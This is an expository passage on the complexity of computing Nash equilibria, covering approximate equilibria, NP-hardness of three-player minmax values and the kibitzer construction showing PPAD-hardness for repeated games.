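For three or more players, the PPAD results apply only to ε-equilibria, though ε may be exponentially small. Finding an exact equilibrium is harder. In a two-player game, once we know which actions each player uses, the probabilities solve a system of linear equations. If the payoffs are ratios of whole numbers, some equilibrium has probabilities that are also ratios of whole numbers, so a computer can print them exactly. With three players, the payoff from an action depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear. Nash described a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium involves the square root of 321, which cannot be written exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal.

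Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP, which contains the search problems that can be expressed as finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. They proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete for games with three or more players.

Allowing approximate answers does not make the problem easy. In an ε-equilibrium, nobody can gain much by deviating, but the strategies may be far from those of any exact equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that getting close to an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. Two such sums can agree to a great many digits, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding the question. Zhang and colleagues find the same divide between two and three players for proper equilibrium,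 a stricter concept in which players may make mistakes but are less likely to make those that hurt their payoff more.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

If ε stays fixed as the game grows, say at 0.01, the two-player problem gets easier. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that there is always an ε-equilibrium in which each player randomizes evenly over a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. They started from any exact equilibrium, drew k actions at random from each player's mixed action, and had each player randomize evenly over their own list. If k is a little more than 2 ln(4n)/ε², there is a positive chance that this changes the payoff of every action of either player by at most ε/2. The listed actions were all best responses in the exact equilibrium, so they are now within ε of the best.

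An algorithm can check every pair of lists of length k without using the exact equilibrium. This takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The running time is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows with n, but only logarithmically. At n = 100, n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10¹³, far more than n³ but far less than 2ⁿ.

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. The simplest achieves ε = 0.5. It picks any action for Row, finds Column's best response to that action, and then finds Row's best response to Column's. Row plays each of its two actions half the time, and Column always plays its one action. Row's first action loses at most 1 compared with its best response, and Row plays it only half the time, so Row can gain at most 0.5 by switching. Column's action is a best response to Row's first action, so Column can gain only when Row plays the second, which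 also limits its average gain to 0.5.

*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lists the improvements since then. The guarantee fell to 0.382, then 0.364, then 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years before reaching 1/3. Li and Li's algorithm lowers it to about 0.3095. They found the algorithm with OpenAI's Codex, which proposed candidates and developed the proof of the guarantee. The best guarantee for three players is 0.5, also found through a search with language models.

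Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game takes about n^(log n) steps, which matches the running time of the algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. His proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which is stronger than the hardness of PPAD. It holds that solving End-of-a-Line takes time exponential in the size of the circuits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The hardness of PPAD alone would probably not have been enough, because if the constant-ε problem were PPAD-complete, the quasi-polynomial algorithm would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time and so refute this hypothesis. Polynomial-time algorithms remain possible for ε between Rubinstein's unspecified constant and 0.3095.

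For games with more players, Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026, under the same hypothesis, that for every ε below 1, however close to 1, there is a number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. They turn a hard two-player game into a game with many players, each of whom submits a sequence of proposed outcomes for the original game. A filter discards low-scoring proposals round by round, and only players who lose no proposals get a payoff of 1. Few players can manage this, so the average payoff is close to 0. But unless the proposals contain an approximate equilibrium of the original game, any player could earn almost 1 by submitting the top-scoring outcome in every round. So if no player can gain more than ε, the proposals must contain an approximate equilibrium of the original game, which can then be extracted.

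### What the proofs of 2026 changed

AI models found several of the newest results. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) used GPT-5.6 to show that the method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is also close to optimal when ε shrinks as the game grows. Earlier techniques had not ruled out a running time with exponent log n/ε instead of log n/ε². Golowich's proof relied on a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD. The conjecture is that in large networks where each player interacts with only a few others, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if a small fraction of the players may ignore their incentives. OpenAI published a proof of this conjecture in September 2026.

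A month later, on 26 October, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the original exponential time hypothesis, a result that might have undermined the lower bounds. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three literals per clause. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, there is some constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in roughly 2^(cn) steps. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof assistant Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough for the refutation. Anthropic's Claude also produced a refutation.

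This matters for games because a 3-SAT formula can describe an end of a line, using about as many variables as the circuits have gates. Faster algorithms for 3-SAT therefore find ends of lines faster too, but the gain is small. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that it disappears for problems whose formulas need n log n variables instead of n. Deng and colleagues point out that the original hypothesis for PPAD allows for savings of this size, so their lower bound and Rubinstein's still hold under it. The faster algorithms do refute a stricter version of the hypothesis that rules out such savings, and an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.9) steps would refute the original too. The PPAD-completeness results would still stand, since they don't depend on either hypothesis, and no result of 2026 gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem.

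### Hard once, easy forever

Since 2006, computing an equilibrium of a two-player game has been presumed intractable if the players meet once, but Littman and Stone's algorithm makes it easy for the same payoff table if they meet forever and care about average payoffs.

Adding one action to a hard two-player game shows how much easier equilibria can be to find when a game is repeated. The original game can have any payoffs between 0 and 1, and each player gets an extra action, "cooperate". If both cooperate, each gets 2. If only one does, the cooperator gets −1 and the other gets 3. Cooperating is worse than every other action, whatever the opponent does, so the one-shot equilibria are exactly those of the original game and just as hard to find.

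In the repeated game, nobody has to find them. Both players can use grim trigger, with any of the original actions as the punishment. A player who defects gets 3 once and then at most 1 per round, instead of 2 every round. These strategies are an equilibrium under average payoffs, and under discounting if γ is at least 1/2, and writing them down takes no computation.

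## Why two players struggle to punish a third, 2007 to 2008

Littman and Stone's algorithm begins by computing the harshest punishment for each player. With two players, a linear program does this quickly, but a third player changes the problem. To hold player 3 to the minmax value, players 1 and 2 need mixed actions that work well together, yet each of them must draw an action separately. If player 1 plays action a with probability x_a and player 2 plays action b with probability y_b, the pair (a, b) comes up with probability x_a · y_b. The punishers' task is then to

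minimize z, subject to

- the sum over all a and b of u₃(a, b, c) · x_a · y_b ≤ z, for every action c of player 3,
- the x's add up to 1 and so do the y's, with no probability below zero.

The unknowns multiply each other, so this is not a linear program. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, contrast it with the case where the punishers can draw the pair (a, b) from a joint distribution. A single unknown w_ab then replaces each product x_a · y_b, and the problem becomes linear again.

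### A coin that player 3 cannot see

A small game shows how much the difference matters. Players 1 and 2 each pick heads (H) or tails (T), and player 3 tries to guess their choice. Player 3 gets 0 if the other two match and the guess is wrong, and 1 otherwise.

| | Player 3 guesses H | Player 3 guesses T |
|---|---|---|
| **Players 1 and 2 both pick H** | 1 | 0 |
| **Players 1 and 2 both pick T** | 0 | 1 |
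| **Players 1 and 2 mismatch** | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that players 1 and 2 can toss one coin in secret and both follow it. Their choices always match, and player 3 guesses right half the time, so player 3's expected payoff is 1/2. Players 1 and 2 can't push this lower, because player 3 can guess at random and be right at least half the time. The coin has to stay secret, because player 3 would get 1 in every round if they saw it.

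Now suppose that they randomize independently, with player 1 picking H with probability p and player 2 with probability q. A guess of H fails only if both pick T, and a guess of T fails only if both pick H. Player 3's expected payoffs are therefore

- 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) from guessing H,
- 1 − pq from guessing T.

The punishers want both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to be large. The product of these two numbers is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q). Since p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4, the product is at most 1/16, so the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) is at most 1/4. Player 3 can therefore always get at least 3/4. If each punisher flips a fair coin, player 3 gets exactly 3/4, so this is the minmax value. The correlated minmax value is 1/2.

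With two independent punishers, the equality in von Neumann's theorem no longer holds. Player 3 can guarantee a payoff of only 1/2, by guessing at random, but the punishers can't force that payoff below 3/4. The folk theorem uses the higher number, so no equilibrium of the repeated game gives player 3 less than 3/4, whether payoffs are averaged or discounted.

The products can also make a search stop before it finds the best punishment. Basilico and colleagues tested a natural shortcut that fixes one punisher's mixed action, finds the other's best one with a linear program, and then swaps roles until nothing improves. If players 1 and 2 both start at H in the guessing game, player 3 guesses H and gets 1. Neither punisher can lower this payoff alone, because moving to T creates a mismatch, which also gives player 3 a payoff of 1. The method can stop there, although the punishers would do better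 if each tossed a coin.

Secret coordination doubles the punishers' chance of leaving player 3 with nothing, from 1/4 to 1/2. Basilico and colleagues proved that with k players and n actions each, coordination can multiply a team's payoff by at most n^(k−2), and that some games reach this limit. With three players and two actions each, the limit is 2, so the guessing game is already the worst case. The loss from not coordinating is smaller in some structured games. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) studies a team that sends traffic through a road network while interceptors slow some of the roads. Without shared randomness, the team's delays rise by a factor that grows at most in proportion to the size of the team, not exponentially, because interceptors can slow a road but not close it.

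### Colouring a network by punishing someone

A nonlinear formula can still be easy to minimize, so the products alone don't prove that the problem is hard. Borgs and colleagues gave the proof in the first version of their paper, in August 2007. They showed that anyone who could quickly compute minmax values in three-player games could also quickly solve the NP-hard problem of colouring a network with three colours.

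Take a network with n nodes, where n is at least 4. Players 1 and 2 each name a node and one of three colours for it. Player 3 names one of the other two players and guesses that player's node. Player 3 gets 1 if the guess is right, and also if the other two contradict each other in one of these ways:

- they name the same node with different colours,
- they name two linked nodes with the same colour.

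Otherwise player 3 gets 0.

If the network has a valid colouring, players 1 and 2 can agree on one in advance. Each then picks a node uniformly at random and names its colour in the agreed colouring. They never contradict each other, so player 3 can only guess a node, and succeeds with probability 1/n. The punishers can't do better, because each must name some node with probability at least 1/n, so the minmax value is exactly 1/n.

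If the network has no valid colouring, player 3 can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). If one of the punishers names some node with at least this probability, player 3 can do so by guessing that node every time.

Suppose instead that both punishers stay below this probability for every node. Then neither can neglect any node either. The other n − 1 nodes together have a probability of at most (n − 1)(1/n + 1/(3n²)), which leaves at least 2/(3n) for the remaining one. As the two punishers choose independently, every pair of nodes comes up with probability at least

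2/(3n) · 2/(3n) = 4/(9n²).

At least one of these pairs must lead to a contradiction. Suppose each punisher colours every node of the network, drawing each node's colour with the probabilities that punisher uses when naming that node. If the two colourings never contradicted each other, they would agree on every node and give linked nodes different colours, which would make a valid colouring, and none exists. So any two colourings contradict each other on at least one pair of nodes, and the punishers contradict each other with probability at least 4/(9n²).

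Player 3 can exploit this by guessing a random node of player 2. The guess is right with probability 1/n, whatever the punishers do. When it is wrong, a contradiction may still pay off, so player 3's expected payoff is at least

1/n + (1 − 1/n) · 4/(9n²) ≥ 1/n + 1/(3n²).

The last step holds because 1 − 1/n is at least 3/4 when n is at least 4. For example, four nodes that are all linked to each other need four colours, so the minmax value of the corresponding game is at least 13/48, or about 0.271. The value is 0.25 for a four-node network that can be coloured with three colours.

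Each punisher in this game has 3n actions. If N = 3n, the gap of 1/(3n²) equals 3/N². Borgs and colleagues therefore stated in their 2007 theorem that approximating the minmax value to within 3/N² is NP-hard in three-player games with N actions per player and payoffs of 0 and 1. Finding the punishing actions is also NP-hard, because a computer that had them could work out player 3's best response and, from that, the minmax value.

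The problem is hard only because players 1 and 2 must randomize independently. If they could coordinate in secret, they would both pick the same random node and call it red. They would never contradict each other, and player 3 would get 1/n whether or not the network had a valid colouring.

### Cruder estimates and smaller games

With 100 actions per player, an error of 3/N² is only 0.0003, and a punishment could be useful without being that precise. In *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008) showed that the problem stays hard even when much larger errors are allowed. Approximating the minmax value to within 1/n^ε, where n is the number of actions per player, is NP-hard for every constant ε above 0. Their proof makes many identical copies of every action, which increases the number of actions without changing the minmax value or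 the gap, so the gap becomes larger relative to the size of the game. If a game with N actions per player grows to M = N²⁰, for example, the gap of 3/N² equals 3/M^0.1. A smaller ε takes more copies, but for any constant ε the larger table is still polynomial in the size of the original.

For a fixed error, they gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm like the one for one-shot equilibria by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. The argument starts from the best pair of punishments and holds player 2's mixed action fixed, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game between players 1 and 3. Player 1 can then randomize evenly over a short list of actions, with a length proportional to log n, and lose very little. With player 1's list held fixed, player 2's mixed action can be replaced in the same way. A computer can then try every pair of lists. This is slow even for small games. By Basilico and colleagues' count,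 a three-player game with ten actions per player and an error of 0.1 requires more than 2⁸⁷ attempts.

Shorter lists would be faster to search, but lists of constant length can fail completely. Suppose player 3 names c actions of each punisher and gets 1 if both punishers choose from the named actions, and 0 otherwise. If each punisher chooses uniformly at random from m actions, player 3's expected payoff is (c/m)², which is close to 0 when m is large. If each punisher uses only c actions, player 3 can name those and always get 1.

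Hansen and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee any error below 1/2. Answering "1/2" every time already guarantees an error of at most 1/2, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin (2012) gave a partial answer in *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant*, based on the planted clique problem. A clique is a group of nodes that are all linked to each other. The problem is to tell whether a network is random or contains a hidden clique somewhat larger than chance would produce. The best polynomial-time methods they knew of could find only much larger cliques, with around √n of the n nodes. In their game, each punisher names a node, and player 3 can bet that the two nodes are not linked. Punishers who know of a hidden clique can defeat this bet by spreading their choices across the clique. Player 3 has other actions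 that pay off if either punisher relies on too few nodes. An algorithm with an error below about 0.19 could tell the two kinds of network apart. This result does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms with errors between about 0.19 and 0.5.

The problem becomes easier if player 3 has few actions. If player 3 has m actions, neither punisher needs to use more than m of their own. A computer can try every choice of m actions for each punisher and solve the small game that results. If player 3 has three actions and the punishers have 100 each, there are about 26 billion such games. For any fixed m, the running time is polynomial, but the exponent grows with m. Hansen and colleagues also showed that an algorithm with a much smaller exponent would find cliques faster than any known method.

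With two actions for player 3 and payoffs of 0 and 1, the minmax value is always 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and a single pass through the table finds it. A third action can make the value irrational. Let players 1 and 2 pick H or T again, and let player 3 bet on one of three events: both pick H, player 1 picks T, or player 2 picks T. If each punisher picks H with probability p, the first bet wins with probability p² and each of the others with probability 1 − p. The best p makes these equal, so p is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Player 3 then gets (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. This is irrational, so no algorithm can print the minmax value as a fraction.

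Deciding exactly whether a minmax value lies below a given number may be even harder than the NP-hard problems above. Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen proved in *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements* (2017) that with three players this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the problem as complete for the class named in its title.

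A more modest goal is to find any equilibrium of the game between the punishers and player 3, treated as a one-shot game in which the punishers' payoff is the negative of player 3's. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) reports that an algorithm from 2023 finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. But an equilibrium may be a poor punishment. In the guessing game, it is an equilibrium for all three players to choose H, which gives player 3 the maximum payoff of 1. The problem is also harder if player 3 has an ally. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an ε-equilibrium between two teams of two is PPAD-complete, even if ε shrinks only as an inverse power of the size of the game.

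### Games with more structure

The colouring game is artificial, and real games often have more structure. Borgs and colleagues examined three common classes of games in later versions of their paper.

In a network congestion game, each player chooses a route and loses time on crowded roads. Computing the threat point is NP-hard in these games too, at least with many players. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a road and each variable into a punisher. Each punisher chooses "true" or "false" and can block the roads whose clauses that choice satisfies. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the punishers can block every road, and the victim always loses 1. Otherwise, a victim who picks a road at random has at least a small chance of finding it free.

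Approximating the minmax value to within 12/n² is NP-hard even in symmetric three-player games, in which all players have the same actions and the same prospects. The colouring game gives its players different roles, so Borgs and colleagues let every player name a node, a colour and a role number, 1 or 2. The victim gets a payoff of 1 if both punishers choose the same role number, so the punishers do best to choose different numbers and then play as they would in the colouring game.

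A computer can approximate threat points well in anonymous games if each player has only a few actions. In these games a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action, but not on who they are. Borgs and colleagues round the punishers' probabilities to multiples of a small number, which changes the victim's payoff only slightly. Only the number of punishers using each mixed action then matters, and a computer can check every combination of these numbers in polynomial time for any fixed error. The folk theorem is of little extra help here, because approximate one-shot equilibria of these games are also easy to find. Borgs and colleagues left open whether there is a natural class of games with three or more players in which one-shot equilibria are hard to find but threat points are easy.

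### Doing without the threat point

An algorithm for repeated games may not need to compute the threat point. Borgs and colleagues wrote that their hardness result "is no real obstacle", because players can use the folk theorem without knowing the harshest punishment. Any punishment is enough if it leaves a defector no better off than following the agreed schedule would.

Some equilibria need no punishment. In the colouring game, the payoffs of players 1 and 2 played no part in the proof, so we can set them to 0 in every outcome. Suppose players 1 and 2 always name the same node in red, and player 3 always guesses that node. Player 3 gets 1 in every round, the highest payoff in the game, and the other two cannot gain by changing strategy. This is an exact equilibrium of the repeated game, with average or discounted payoffs, and it is easy to find even though computing player 3's minmax value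 in the same game is NP-hard. Borgs and colleagues therefore needed a different game to show that finding any equilibrium is hard.

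## Why finding any three-player equilibrium is hard, 2007 to 2010

To show that every equilibrium of a repeated game can be hard to find, Borgs and colleagues took a one-shot game and added a player who gains from the others' mistakes. They called this player the critic in their first report, in August 2007, and the kibitzer by November, after the onlooker who gives unwanted advice at a card or chess game. With a kibitzer, the original players can be in equilibrium only if they play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. An algorithm that solves repeated three-player games would therefore also solve one-shot two-player games.

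### A player who profits from mistakes

Take any one-shot game with k players, and write a for the list of actions they choose. In the new game these players keep their actions, and the kibitzer joins as player k + 1. While the others choose, the kibitzer names one of them, player j, and an action āⱼ that j might have played instead. The payoffs for the round are

- uⱼ(a) − uⱼ(āⱼ, a₋ⱼ) for player j,
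- uⱼ(āⱼ, a₋ⱼ) − uⱼ(a) for the kibitzer,
- 0 for everyone else.

If the suggested action would have earned j more in the original game, j pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays j the difference. The players receive only these transfers, not the original payoffs. The new game is still of manageable size. If the original has two players with n actions each, the kibitzer has 2n actions and the payoff table has 6n³ entries. If the original payoffs are all 0 or 1, the new ones are all −1, 0 or 1.

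In matching pennies, players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose player 1 plays heads 60% of the time and player 2 tosses a fair coin. Player 2 breaks even on average, but would win an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by always playing tails. The kibitzer therefore names player 2 and tails.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Probability | Kibitzer's payoff |
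|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.3 | 2 |
| Tails | Heads | 0.2 | −2 |
| Either | Tails | 0.5 | 0 |

The kibitzer's expected payoff is 0.3 · 2 − 0.2 · 2 = 0.2 a round. If player 2 responded by always playing tails, the kibitzer would name player 1 and tails instead, and earn 1.2 a round. The kibitzer can expect a profit unless both players toss fair coins.

The most the kibitzer can expect from a round is the largest amount any original player could gain by changing their action alone. That amount is 0 if the players' mixed actions are a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and at most ε if they are an ε-equilibrium.

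### Every round must be an equilibrium

Suppose the k + 1 players play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, with discounted payoffs and any γ between 0 and 1. The proof has three steps.

1. Nobody expects less than 0. After any history, each player can work out the others' mixed actions from their strategies. An original player can respond with the action that would be best in the original game. This leaves no mistake for the kibitzer to exploit, so the player expects at least 0 in that round. The kibitzer can get exactly 0 by copying player 1, which means naming player 1 and drawing the suggestion from player 1's own mixed action. Anyone who expected less than 0 overall would gain by switching to one of these methods.
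2. Everybody expects exactly 0. The payoffs in each round add up to 0, so if nobody's expected total is negative, nobody's is positive either. The same reasoning applies from any later point that the players reach with positive probability, because a player could follow the equilibrium up to that point and switch afterwards.
3. Now suppose that, at some such point, the original players' mixed actions are not an equilibrium of the original game. The kibitzer can name the player with the most to gain and that player's best action, which earns a positive amount in this round, and then copy player 1 forever for 0. This beats the 0 that the kibitzer expects from staying with the equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

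So in every round the original players play an equilibrium of the one-shot game, however patient everyone is. They may do anything after histories that never occur, because a Nash equilibrium puts no condition on those. In the kibitzer's version of matching pennies, players 1 and 2 must each choose heads or tails with equal probability in every round.

Equilibria of this kind always exist, because nobody can gain by deviating when the original players repeat a one-shot equilibrium and the kibitzer copies player 1. The hard part is finding the one-shot equilibrium.

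### Extracting an approximate equilibrium

Algorithms often return approximate equilibria, so the proof has to allow for small errors. In an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game, everybody gets at least −ε, because a player with less could gain more than ε by securing 0. As the payoffs add up to 0, the kibitzer gets at most kε, and could get at most (k + 1)ε by changing strategy. One possible change is to exploit the largest mistake in the first round and copy player 1 afterwards. If that mistake is worth r, the change earns (1 − γ)r, because the first round has a weight of 1 − γ in the discounted payoff. Therefore

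r ≤ (k + 1)ε / (1 − γ),

and the first-round mixed actions are an equilibrium of the original game up to this error.

The bound becomes useless when the players are patient. Suppose γ is 0.99 and, in matching pennies, player 1 plays heads for certain in the first round, with fair coins everywhere else. The kibitzer could earn 1 by naming player 2 and tails in that round, but this adds only 0.01 to the discounted payoff. The strategies are therefore a 0.01-equilibrium of the repeated game, although player 1's first move is as bad as possible. In the second round, however, the players play an exact equilibrium of matching pennies.

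Borgs and colleagues therefore search through many rounds. Their extraction algorithm takes the players' strategy machines and simulates a game between them:

1. Start with an empty history.
2. In each round, ask the original players' machines for their mixed actions. If these form an ε-equilibrium of the original game, stop and output them.
3. Otherwise, let the kibitzer name the most profitable suggestion, draw the other players' actions at random from their mixed actions, add the round to the history, and continue.
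4. After about 1/(1 − γ) rounds without success, start again from the beginning.

This works if the machines form an ε/(8k)-equilibrium of the repeated game. By the argument above, no strategy can then earn the kibitzer more than (k + 1)ε/(8k), which is at most ε/4. In the simulation, the kibitzer exploits the largest mistake in every round, and its expected payoff is never negative. The simulated rounds carry at least 63% of the weight in the discounted payoff. The expected weighted average of the mistakes in these rounds is therefore at most (ε/4)/0.63, or about 0.4ε.

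By Markov's inequality, this average is at most twice its expected value in at least half of all runs. In those runs it is at most about 0.8ε, so at least one round has a mistake smaller than ε, and the algorithm stops at that round. The algorithm needs at most two runs on average.

The error now grows by a factor of 8k, regardless of the discount factor γ. With two original players (k = 2) and γ = 0.99, a 0.001-equilibrium of the repeated game yields a 0.016-equilibrium of the one-shot game, whereas the first-round bound would guarantee only a 0.3-equilibrium.

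### What the theorem requires

The main result, Theorem 3 in the paper, holds for any positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. The input is a three-player game with n actions per player and payoffs of −1, 0 and 1. The task is to output three strategy machines that form an ε-equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game with discounted payoffs, where

- the error is ε = 1/n^c₁,
- the discount factor satisfies 1 − γ ≥ 1/n^c₂,
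- each machine takes at most (nt)^c₃ steps to choose an action after t rounds.

Borgs and colleagues proved that this task is PPAD-hard under randomized reductions, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD. The reductions are randomized because the extraction algorithm draws actions at random.

The proof starts from Chen, Teng and Valiant's hardness result for two-player win-lose games, which holds when the permitted error is any fixed inverse power of n. It adds a kibitzer to such a game, runs the supposed algorithm for repeated games, and extracts an equilibrium of the original game. If the repeated game's error is 1/n, the extracted equilibrium has an error of at most 16/n. This is at most 1/√n when n is at least 256, and finding a 1/√n-equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Smaller games have bounded size, so exhaustive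 search can solve them.

The condition on γ keeps the simulation short, since the extraction algorithm has to play through about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. The machines need a time limit because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a short program could otherwise compute a one-shot equilibrium by brute force at the start of each round and play its part in it. An algorithm could print that program immediately without computing an equilibrium itself.

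The construction works for any number of players, so if finding an equilibrium is hard in one-shot games with k players, it is also hard in infinitely repeated games with k + 1 players. This doesn't contradict Littman and Stone's algorithm for two-player repeated games, because there k = 1 and the one-shot game has a single player, who only has to pick the best action.

The repeated problem is also no harder than the one-shot problem with the same players, because they can simply repeat an approximate one-shot equilibrium. For three or more players, no general method can be fundamentally faster than solving the one-shot game, unless PPAD problems are easy. The theorem also implies that no fast learning rule can be a best reply to itself in every repeated game with three or more players.

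### Nothing to gain by cooperating

In the kibitzer's games, every player's minmax value is 0, so the threat point takes no computation. An equilibrium is hard to find because the threat is hard to carry out. The original players can hold the kibitzer to 0 only by playing an equilibrium of the original game. In the colouring game of the previous section, by contrast, an equilibrium was easy to find but the minmax value was hard to compute.

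These games also offer no gains from cooperation. The payoffs in every outcome add up to 0, so no schedule can give everybody more than their minmax value. Adding a kibitzer removes even the gains that the original game had. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the construction firms' payoffs, two players can sustain mutual cooperation if γ is at least 1/2. With a kibitzer, they no longer receive 3 each when both cooperate, because the kibitzer names one of them and the action "defect", and collects 5 − 3 = 2. Both firms then defect in every round of every equilibrium, for any γ below 1.

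Borgs and colleagues addressed this objection in a footnote to their first report and kept the footnote in later versions. Many versions of the folk theorem concern payoffs strictly above the minmax values, and no such payoffs are feasible in the kibitzer's games. To fix this, they give each player a second version of every action, which also lowers each opponent's payoff by a small amount d without changing the player's own payoff. Each player has k opponents, so the minmax values fall from 0 to −kd. All players now do better if none of them uses the damaging versions. Borgs and colleagues write that the analysis stays essentially the same if d is below ε/(2k).

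But this condition keeps the benefit of cooperation, kd, below ε/2, which is half the error that the equilibrium already tolerates. The footnote resolves the technical objection, because the strict folk theorem now applies to some payoffs, but it doesn't show that cooperation is hard to find when the players have much to gain from it.

In fact, the same game becomes easy if d is large enough. Suppose the original game has two players and payoffs between 0 and 1, and let d be 0.25, so that two opponents can lower a player's payoff by 0.5. Players 1 and 2 can agree on any two actions and repeat them forever, while the kibitzer keeps naming player 1 and the action that player 1 is already playing. Nobody does any damage, and everybody gets 0. The players enforce this arrangement with two threats:

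- If player 1 or player 2 deviates, the kibitzer names the other one from then on, and both opponents do damage. The deviator gets −0.5 a round.
- If the kibitzer deviates, players 1 and 2 do damage and play an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Li and Li's algorithm quickly finds one with an error of at most about 0.31, so the kibitzer gets at most 0.31 − 0.5 = −0.19 a round.

A player who deviates gains at most 1 in the first round and loses in every later round. The strategies are therefore an exact Nash equilibrium if γ is at least about 0.84, and a computer can find them in polynomial time even if the original game is hard.

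Smaller gains from cooperation also help. Suppose a schedule in a three-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 gives every player at least a fixed amount g more than their minmax value. The quasi-polynomial algorithm of Hansen and colleagues can find punishments within g/2 of the harshest, which can enforce the schedule if the players are patient enough. The PPAD-hardness proof therefore applies to games where the gains from cooperation are zero or shrink as the game grows.

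Andersen and Conitzer tested a method for repeated games that draws punishments at random and looks for an outcome that every player prefers to being punished. The method did worst on games that were zero-sum or close to it, although two-player zero-sum games are among the easiest to solve when played only once.

### Average payoffs

The proof depends on discounting, because a gain in one round must affect a player's overall payoff, but several papers cite the theorem in work on average payoffs. Roth, Balcan and colleagues (2009), in *On the Equilibria of Alternating Move Games*, give a fast approximation algorithm for players who take turns, and cite the theorem to argue that none exists when three or more players move at the same time. Velner (2012), in *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games*, repeats the contrast, and Andersen and Conitzer also cite the theorem for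 average payoffs. Neither Roth and colleagues nor Andersen and Conitzer extend the proof to that setting. Dargaj and Simonsen and *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) state the theorem only for discounted payoffs.

With average payoffs, the difficulty depends on what counts as a strategy. If the machines only have to meet the theorem's time limit, the problem is easy for any number of players. The limit in round t is (nt)^c₃ steps, which grows as the game goes on. Every machine can run the same exhaustive search for as long as the limit allows and play the best approximate one-shot equilibrium found so far. The error shrinks towards 0, and the rounds in which it was large don't affect the long-run average. These strategies therefore form an exact Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can print them immediately. They have no practical use, because the search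 might take longer than the age of the universe to find a good approximation.

The problem becomes hard again if the algorithm must output finite automata with every state written out. Suppose players 1 and 2 have automata with S states each, which form an ε-equilibrium with some strategy for the kibitzer. The two automata have S² joint states. If player 1 or 2 could gain more than 3ε by switching actions in every joint state, the kibitzer could earn more than 3ε in every round, which is more than a three-player ε-equilibrium allows. So in at least one joint state, the mixed actions form a 3ε-equilibrium of the original game, and a computer can find it by checking every joint state. This version doesn't need random simulation.

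### Fixed errors, symmetric games and limited players

In Theorem 3, the permitted error can shrink as the game grows. If ε stays fixed, Rubinstein's lower bound for one-shot games extends to repeated games, because the extraction algorithm increases the error only by a factor of 16 when the original game has two players. Finding an ε-equilibrium of a repeated three-player game therefore takes about n^(log n) steps for some small constant ε. This assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, in a form that covers randomized algorithms. For large enough errors the problem is easy, because a fast algorithm can find an approximate one-shot equilibrium for the players to repeat.

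Later researchers used the kibitzer to prove limits on learning. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) adapts the construction to three-player games in which the situation changes from round to round. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2023) repeats the kibitzer's game a limited number of times and proves hardness at a constant error, again under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. The paper leaves open whether this result extends to two players. A proof might need a very different approach, because Littman and Stone's algorithm already solves infinitely repeated two-player games.

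The theorem doesn't cover symmetric games, because adding a kibitzer destroys the symmetry. Borgs and colleagues conjectured that finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-hard in repeated symmetric games with three or more players. They reported that many sophisticated attempts to avoid the asymmetry had failed once the players could respond to past rounds.

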